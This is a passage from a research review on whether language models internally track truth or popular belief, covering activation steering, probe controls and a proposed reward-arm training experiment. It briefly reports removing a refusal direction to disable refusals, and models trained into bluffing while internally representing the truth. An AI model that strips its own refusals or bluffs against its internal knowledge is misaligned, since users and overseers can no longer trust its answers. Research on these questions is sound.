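the share of the possible increase that steering achieved. For true statements pushed towards FALSE, it is (P̃⁺ − P⁺) / (−1 − P⁺). If false statements start at −0.6 and steering raises them to +0.7, the effect is 1.3 / 1.6 ≈ 0.81.

Marks and Tegmark instead divide by the original gap between true and false statements. If true statements average +0.8, the same change gives 1.3 / 1.4 ≈ 0.93. The two scales can differ much more for a less confident model. Suppose a base model gives true statements +0.3 and false ones −0.3, and steering raises the false ones to +0.3. Marks and Tegmark's scale gives 1, while Du and colleagues' gives 0.6 / 1.3 ≈ 0.46. On Du and colleagues' scale, a base model could seem to rely on its truth signal less than a chat model does, merely because its answers are less confident.

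### Steering later checkpoints with the base model's direction

Du and colleagues steered the same three Llama 3.1 8B models whose probes they had compared. They took each direction from five datasets and tested it on the sixth, with these intervention effects:

| Test statements | Base, own direction | SFT, own | SFT, base direction | Instruct, own | Instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
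| Cities and countries | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction did better than the later model's own direction in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by at most 0.04. A slightly longer base vector could explain these margins, since λ was always 1 or −1.

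A direction extracted from a base model does not always transfer to the instruct model. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Post-training therefore changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents whatever separates true from false on simple facts.

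A steering direction could include popular belief as well as truth. In the truth-heavy toy model from the first section, "Paris is in Japan" has the activation (−3, −1). Adding the direction (6, 2) gives (3, 1), the activation of "Paris is in France". This reverses both truth and popular belief, so we can't tell from the new answer which of them the later layers used.

Steering along a direction can flip a model's answers even if the direction is a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark steered Llama 2 13B along a direction built from likely and unlikely nonfactual text. On their scale, it had an effect of 0.70 for false statements and 0.54 for true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for a direction built from facts about cities and their negations. They tested it on Spanish translations, where the true statements are also the likely ones. A human-belief direction could similarly succeed on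 ordinary facts, where the true statements are usually also the ones people believe.

### Steering on popular misconceptions

The classic steering experiment on misconceptions dates from 2023. *Inference-Time Intervention* steers attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token position to another. The method trains a probe on each head with labelled TruthfulQA answers, selects the most accurate heads, and shifts their outputs from the average false answer towards the average true one while the model writes. Results for LLaMA-7B and two models fine-tuned from it were:

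| Model | Truthful and informative | Multiple-choice accuracy | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 42.3% | 25.7% → 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% | 1.41 |

The disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. A random direction raised LLaMA's first score only to 31.2%, and a CCS direction raised it to 33.4%. Steering also helped somewhat on three other question sets, so the gain was not limited to TruthfulQA. On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, for example, the score rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

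Steering improved written answers almost three times as much in Alpaca as in LLaMA. But it also disturbed Alpaca more than twice as much, and the gains in multiple-choice accuracy were similar (4.1 points in Alpaca and 3.1 in LLaMA), so the larger gain in written answers is weak evidence that fine-tuning made the models more responsive to truth.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. If TruthfulQA's false answers are popular and its true ones are not, the direction mixes truth with the opposite of popular belief. In the truth-heavy toy model, the direction would be (3, −1) − (−3, 1) = (6, −2). Steering along it could improve answers by strengthening the truth feature, suppressing the popular-belief feature, or both.

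Later work mostly tried to steer with less damage. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adapts the steering strength to each answer, because steering every answer equally can spoil those that were already correct. *LinEAS* (2025) uses MMLU to check for side effects. With only 32 training examples, a rival method either scored below the unsteered model on TruthfulQA or failed completely on MMLU, depending on the model.

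*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between a probe that corrects for variation within each class and the difference in means, comparing them at equal KL divergence on neutral text. On TruthfulQA, steering with the most accurate probe direction changed the models' preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means. A researcher who steers with the most accurate probe could therefore seriously underestimate how much a model uses a feature.

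### A test with two directions

To find out whether a model uses truth or popular belief, a researcher has to push each one separately:

1. At each checkpoint, estimate a truth direction t and a human-belief direction b from the four balanced groups of statements, using differences in means and half of the topics.
2. Scale both to length 1 and remove their overlap. If c is their cosine similarity, the new directions are t − c·b and b − c·t.
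3. Rescale the new directions to the same length, such as 5% of the average length of that checkpoint's activations.
4. Add and subtract each direction on divergent statements from the other topics, and record the change in the log-odds of TRUE against FALSE.
5. Repeat the last step on ordinary facts.

For example, if t = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), then c = 0.6 and the new truth direction is (0.64, −0.48). A step along this direction changes the human-belief score by 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.

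There are four possible results on the divergent statements:

| Truth push changes answers | Belief push changes answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model judges these statements by truth. A human-belief feature may exist, but it has little effect on this judgement. |
| No | Yes | The model judges them by popular belief or something close to it, such as rater approval, even if a probe can decode truth. |
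| Yes | Yes | The model uses both, and the ratio of the two effects can be compared across checkpoints. |
| No | No | The test is inconclusive. |

If the argument from rewards is right, the effect of popular belief relative to truth should grow after RLHF and shrink after outcome training.

When neither push has an effect, the model may use other signals, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or estimated the direction poorly. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that steering works better for concepts whose two classes are well separated in the activations. In a synthetic experiment, estimates of a concept's actual direction were also more accurate when the classes were better separated. A weak effect from steering along the human-belief direction is therefore more convincing evidence that the model makes little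 use of that feature if the direction separates believed from disbelieved statements about as well as the truth direction separates true from false ones.

Pushes of equal length measure how sensitive the later layers are to each feature, not how much each feature contributes to the answers. In Model B, one of the two toy models that gave identical answers in an earlier section, truth contributes more, as the model's correct answers suggest, but equal pushes make belief seem dominant. The model has a truth signal of ±3 and a belief signal of ±1, and its later layers calculate truth + 2 × belief. A push of length 1 therefore changes the result by 1 along truth and by 2 along belief. But changing a statement from false to true moves both the truth signal and the result by 6, while changing it from disbelieved to believed moves the belief signal by 2 and the result by 4. The researcher should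 therefore also steer each feature by its natural gap, which is the average distance between its two classes along that direction.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used a similar design for moral reasoning. It steered a Qwen model along separate directions for rules and consequences, on test items sorted by what each consideration permits. This shows that the design is workable, but truth and popular belief may be harder to separate than rules and consequences.

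Steering could also test whether a change in feature use explains a change in behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examined how often a model follows a document that contradicts its memory. DPO raised the rate from 46.7% to 75.9%. Steering the base model raised it to 58.4%, which is 40% of DPO's gain, although the strongest steering that passed the side-effect checks recovered only 35%. Similarly, if preference training worsens answers to divergent questions, a researcher could steer the base model towards popular belief and see how much of the decline this reproduces.

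### Faults and controls

Steering along a supposed truth direction may only make the model more likely to say "true" or to agree. This is a particular risk in Du and colleagues' experiment, because they took their directions from the last token of the prompt, where the model may already be preparing its answer. Marks and Tegmark instead steered at the end of the statement, before the prompt asked for the label. The researcher should also steer there, and should reverse half of the questions, for example by asking "Is this statement false?" Steering that makes the model treat the statement as true should then make "no" more likely, while steering that only makes it agree would still favour "yes".

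The researcher should also report results for true and false statements separately. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering along one direction made a Gemma model more truthful when the correct answer had the value 1 and less truthful when it had the value 0. Steering the opposite way reversed the pattern. Averaging over both kinds of question could hide this effect, and an unbalanced test set could make it look like a gain in truthfulness.

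Large steering steps can damage the model. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), the benefit of steering peaked, then collapsed at about twice the best strength. The researcher should test several small strengths and use the range in which the effect grows steadily. The two directions should be compared both at equal length and at equal KL divergence on unrelated text.

Steering with random directions measures how much any change of the same size affects the answers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds of control directions, which were random directions of the same length, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions with the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Their average effects were near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real directions. But a single random direction can have a large effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction changed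 an OLMo model's behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. A study of truth and belief therefore needs many random directions at each checkpoint.

Checkpoints also differ in the size of their activations, so the same vector can have a large effect on one checkpoint and a small effect on another. Sadeghi and Becker multiply each steering vector by the length of the activation it changes. But they still had to use strengths ten times smaller for a Gemma model than for Llama and Qwen, so vectors of the same relative length can disturb models by different amounts.

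Differences in confidence between checkpoints can also distort the comparison. If steering raises the log-odds of TRUE by 3, the probability rises from 27% to 88% in a checkpoint that starts at −1, but only from 0.2% to 5% in one that starts at −6. Measuring the effects in log-odds avoids this problem, but if post-training doubles all the log-odds, it also doubles both steering effects. The ratio of the belief effect to the truth effect within each checkpoint stays the same, so the ratio is better for comparing checkpoints.

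Removing the overlap is harder to justify. Because the groups are balanced, the overlap doesn't come from correlated labels, but the model may store part of its truth signal in the same place as popular belief, and step 2 would discard that part. The effect is hard to predict. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions along directions specific to one kind of truth and along directions shared by many kinds, including answers that deferred to a user. The specific directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.05 on average (in log-probability), while the shared ones reduced it by 0.07. Removing a shared component might therefore make a truth direction more effective, though both changes were small and the shared component in that study was not popular belief.

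The researcher can check how much the overlap between the two directions matters by steering with the original directions, the directions with the overlap removed, and the shared part alone (t + b, rescaled). If the shared part has by far the largest effect, the test can't show whether the model's answers depend on the truth feature or the human-belief feature. A single direction may miss part of a feature, since *Inference-Time Intervention* found that a second direction, at right angles to the first, still separated true from false answers better than chance. Repeating the test with two or three directions per feature would show whether the result depends on the number of directions used.

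## Designing a comparison that isolates the training objective

If a probe shows that popular belief has more weight in a preference-trained checkpoint than in its base model, the rewards could be the reason, but so could anything else that changed between the two checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo 2 through four public stages, but they call their comparison observational and note that it does not isolate the effect of any one objective. To isolate the effect of the rewards, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in what earns a reward.

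### Public checkpoint families

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo and Tülu, publishes the most complete sequences of model releases. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists releases from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final model for OLMo 2 at four sizes, Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, an updated 32-billion-parameter version, and Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds thousands of intermediate checkpoints from OLMo 2's training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another release that covers every major training stage.

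In all these sequences, several things change along with the objective:

| What changes | Example | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One stage includes more health questions than another | A reward strengthened truth, when the model only read more corrections of myths |
| Order | DPO follows SFT | DPO had an effect that actually depends on the earlier SFT |
| Prompt format | Base models read plain text, chat models a template | Training changed a signal that the template changed |
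| Amount | Tülu 3 used far more preference pairs than outcome prompts | Outcome training has a weak effect, when there was just less of it |

Stage names can also be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues describe how the preference data for Olmo 3 pair an answer from a stronger language model with one from a weaker model. Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint therefore provides little evidence about human approval. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and "aligned" checkpoints across model families, where "aligned" means DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 but reinforcement learning for DeepSeekMath.

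*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) calls the Tülu 3 stages a "causal ladder". The rate of confident errors rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after SFT. Answers were about the same length at every stage, so length does not explain the increase, but the new data or the new format still could.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a more careful study of Olmo's stages, has the same limit. It examined how a poster's job affects a model's fact-checking of their claim. Probes could identify the job almost perfectly at every stage. The job's effect on the model's verdicts reversed at SFT and then stayed the same size, while its effect on the internal states roughly doubled between SFT and the final model. So an internal signal can keep changing after the answers have settled, but comparing successive stages can't show whether the preference objective, the preference data or just more training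 caused the change.

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models come closest to isolating an objective, because they skip SFT and DPO. Ettinger and colleagues also removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning questions and the earlier training text, since leaked test questions can make arbitrary rewards look as effective as correct ones. But there is no comparison model trained on the same questions and rewarded for popular or approved answers.

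### Copies of one model with different rewards

A controlled experiment would copy one starting model into several arms. Every arm would get the same questions, in the same order and format, with the same algorithm and number of steps. Only the rewarded answer would differ. For the question "How does sugar affect how active children are?", the arms could be:

| Arm | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| Popular | "It makes them more active" |
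| Rater-approved | The answer that most raters approved when they saw sample responses |
| Correct | "It makes no difference" |
| Unpopular error | "It makes them less active" |
| Random | Any answer, with a fixed probability |

The comparison needs the unpopular-error arm because training on falsehoods can have side effects, as it did when Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice. If the popular-error and unpopular-error arms change in the same way, the change probably comes from rewarding errors, whether or not they are popular.

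The rater-approved arm should use the raters' majority choice as a yes-or-no reward. Paying each answer in proportion to its approval would make this arm's training weaker. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best policy when training also penalises distance from the starting model:

π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × exp(β × reward)

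Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With β = 4, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 55. If 75% of raters approve one answer and 25% the other, the gap is 0.5 and the odds grow by a factor of about 7.

Many base models do not answer in a usable format, so the model may need a short round of SFT. The researcher should do this once, before making the copies, because SFT alone can change a model's representations a lot. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the probe direction for whether a model recognises a test was nearly identical in Olmo's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints (cosine at least 0.998), but its cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters.

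The researcher would then test all the arms on topics absent from training. Otherwise an arm could do well by memorising that the answer about sugar is "no difference".

### Experiments close to this design

No published experiment appears to have trained such arms on popular beliefs. The nearest one uses logic puzzles. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a set of facts and rules and asked whether a goal could be derived from them. The reward for answering "derivable" was 1 with a valid proof and a smaller amount, b, without one. The reward for answering "underivable" was r, which was larger than b, but the model received it only if it also correctly listed everything that could be derived. On an underivable puzzle, the model could bluff and be certain of receiving b, or attempt the honest answer and receive r with probability p.

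They compared this checked reward with a lottery that gave a reward of r for any honest attempt with probability p, fixed at the starting model's success rate. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the checked reward increased as the model improved. In one comparison, b was 0.60 and an attempt was worth 0.57 on average, so bluffing was slightly better rewarded at first. All four models trained with the checked reward became less honest and then recovered, giving the honest answer on 68% to 85% of underivable puzzles after 160 steps. All four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

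Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a truth probe before this training and kept it fixed. In ten collapsed models, it still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. They conclude that the models still represented the truth and were bluffing. The ranking supports this, but the scores had also moved towards the answers the models now gave, so the probe may partly detect the answer a model is about to give. Since nobody has an opinion about these puzzles, the experiment can't show whether features for popular belief would have strengthened.

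Dierking and colleagues used the same questions to train copies of a model towards opposite sides of six cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, including those about work and family, topics absent from training. Later they also lost much of their ability to recognise which answer fitted the opposing view. Fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of their ability to argue the other side on request.

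This suggests that rewards for popular answers could affect topics outside the training set. It also suggests adding a test that asks each arm what most people believe and what experiments found, separately from what is true. But values have no correct answer, and the researchers measured only outputs.

### Training questions on which the rewards disagree

The training set needs questions on which the popular answer is wrong, because the popular arm and the correct arm would receive identical rewards on an ordinary factual question like "Is Paris in France?"

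If the popular answer were wrong on every training question, the model trained on correct answers could learn to reject whatever people believe. Mixing in an equal number of questions on which the popular answer is right removes this shortcut, because rejecting the popular answer would then be wrong half the time.

Another shortcut is to answer "no difference" to everything, which the correct arm might learn because most myths claim an effect that does not exist. Bottman and Oblomkov observed a severe case when they trained a model to judge whether programs contained bugs, using only buggy programs. After 30 steps, it called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80%. "No difference" should therefore be the right answer as often as the alternatives are, and the popular answer as often as they are.

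Mathematics and code can't supply enough conflicts, but three other sources could:

- **Forecasts.** Researchers ask a sample of people to predict events and wait for the outcomes. The events happen after the model's training text ends, so it can't have memorised them. But a well-informed forecast can still turn out wrong, which makes the reward noisy.
- **Experimental results.** People predict what a published experiment found, as they could for sugar and hyperactivity. The outcome is usually more reliable than a single event, especially if other groups have repeated the experiment, but the model may have read the paper.
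- **Medical outcomes.** A survey records whether people expect a treatment to work, and clinical trials show whether it did. The popular answer is often confident here, though the evidence may depend on the dose or the patients.

Forecasts test whether a reward teaches the model to work out new answers, while experiments and trials mainly test whether the reward brings out knowledge the model already has, so the two sets of results should be reported separately.

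The starting model must also give more than one answer to a question. In GRPO, which Bottman and Oblomkov also used, a question teaches the model something only if its group of sampled answers earns different rewards. With two possible answers, the expected push on a question is proportional to

h(1 − h) × (difference in reward),

where h is the probability of one of the answers. If the model gives the popular answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both answers, so the popular arm learns almost nothing from that question. At 50%, 99% of groups do.

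### How quickly the reward levels off

Even with identical steps, one arm may learn faster than another. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer 80% of the time and the popular but wrong answer 20% of the time. If each step changes the log-odds of the target answer in proportion to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of that answer, reaching 95% popular answers takes about 1.7 times as many steps as reaching 95% correct answers. Comparing the arms after a fixed number of steps could then make the correct-answer arm look more strongly affected.

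Real models differ far more than this. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on only eight maths problems and recorded when the average reward first reached 99% of its maximum:

| Model | Steps to this point | Gain on a maths benchmark by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
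| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

The Llama model reached full reward fastest, but its gains transferred least to new problems. Many of its correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests memorisation. Further training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by SFT on worked reasoning, made the base version of the same model learn more slowly and generalise better. A model's training before reinforcement learning can therefore matter as much as the reward.

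Their experiment on wrong labels resembles the popular arm, because they replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Test results mostly stayed close to normal when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong labels, while Llama's results got worse at 50%. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every error rate, so it fitted the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. A model like this, trained in the popular arm, might learn the rewarded answers without any lasting change in how it represents truth or belief.

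The random arm may change too. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that combined a maths instruction with a meaningless question. In the best of 32 runs, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the maths instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompts apparently brought out abilities the model already had. The study should therefore compare each arm with both the random arm and the untrained copy.

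A model's prior knowledge is also hard to judge from its accuracy. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. When both were trained with the same reward for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

The researcher should save checkpoints throughout each run and compare the arms after equal numbers of steps and again at equal progress, such as 90% of the maximum reward. Some arms may never reach that level. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, three attempts to reward a model for acting differently depending on its role all failed, and one ended with the reward that constant deception would earn. If an arm hasn't learned its rewarded answers, the researcher can't use unchanged probe results to judge the objective's effect.

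### From results to conclusions

The next table shows how to interpret the popular arm's results on topics absent from training, compared with the random arm's. The same table applies to the correct arm with truth and belief swapped.

| Probe: truth-belief difference | Consistency method | Steering | Answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | More solutions follow belief | Belief gains influence over truth | More popular errors | Popular belief gained on truth inside the model, and the model uses it |
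| Same | Same | Belief gains influence over truth | More popular errors | The signals are similar, but later layers weight them differently |
| Same | Same | Same | More popular errors | Only the output changed, as far as these methods can detect |
| Same | More solutions follow belief | Same | Same | Popular belief became more salient without affecting the answers |
| Falls | Same or more follow belief | Same | Same | The activations changed in a way that these answers don't depend on, or the probe tracks something new |
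| Same after rescaling | Same | Both pushes have larger effects | Mixed | Both features may have strengthened |

If the correct arm shows the same change as the popular arm, the change probably comes from reinforcement learning itself or the questions rather than the objective.

Training could realistically change only the model's output. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that outcome training improved arithmetic by changing the distribution of final outputs and left the internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. Before drawing the same conclusion about truth and popular belief, the researcher should repeat the measurements at later layers, since the change may begin after the probed layer. The model with implanted claims, described earlier as a positive control, would show whether the methods could have detected an internal change.

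The truth-belief difference can stay the same when both features strengthen. In the truth-heavy toy model, truth has size 3 and belief has size 1, and the difference after rescaling is 0.80. Doubling the sizes to 6 and 2 leaves it at 0.80. This happens because rescaling fixes the gap between ordinary true and false statements at 1, and that gap is the sum of the two influences, so one rescaled influence can rise only if the other falls.

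A researcher can detect a joint increase by training separate truth and belief probes on the four balanced groups and dividing each probe's gap by the spread of its scores within the groups. If both ratios double, both signals have become clearer, but if the gaps and spreads all double, the ratios stay the same and the activations have only become larger.

### Repeated runs and choices fixed in advance

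Reinforcement learning is random enough that one run per arm could give the wrong answer. Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint 16 times on the same stored responses with random rewards. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80%, which accounts for 4.2 of those points. Two of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs had the same reward and looked alike for 30 steps, but honesty recovered in only one. *Why2Speak* (2026) has an appendix on how single-run comparisons of rewards can mislead.

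The number of runs limits precision even if each run is tested on hundreds of statements. Suppose the truth-belief difference varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 0.10. With five runs per arm, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two arms is about

2.31 × 0.10 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.15.

With ten runs it is about 0.09. Five arms with ten runs each make 50 runs. That is feasible for small models if the runs are as short as Bottman and Oblomkov's, most of which took 100 to 160 steps. The researcher should report every run, because an average can hide a split like the one Mao and colleagues found. Repeating the experiment with at least one other model family would show whether the result depends on prior knowledge.

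Many choices could produce an apparent effect, including the layer, the probe, the prompt format and the checkpoint at which arms are compared. *From Leniency to Suspicion* shows how to limit these choices. After an exploratory phase, the study fixed its layers, predictions and controls, then repeated the procedure at four training stages on 400 claims it had not used before. Before one set of runs, Bottman and Oblomkov also recorded a forecast that gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

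A study of truth and belief should likewise publish the survey results for its statements, its exclusion rules, the number of runs and its decision table before training the arms. It should also state how large a change can be and still count as "same", because a small sample could hide a real change.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the most capable closed models. They can sometimes fine-tune such a model and read the probabilities of its answers, as Dierking and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They could therefore run some of the arms, but fill in only the "Answers" column of the decision table. If the model then gave popular errors more often, that result would fit three different conclusions, ranging from a change inside the model to a change in the output alone.

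The developer would have to do the probing and steering, or give an evaluator access to the activations. Otherwise researchers have to rely on open models and assume that larger ones respond to rewards in the same way. Qwen and Llama respond differently even at similar sizes, so that assumption is risky.
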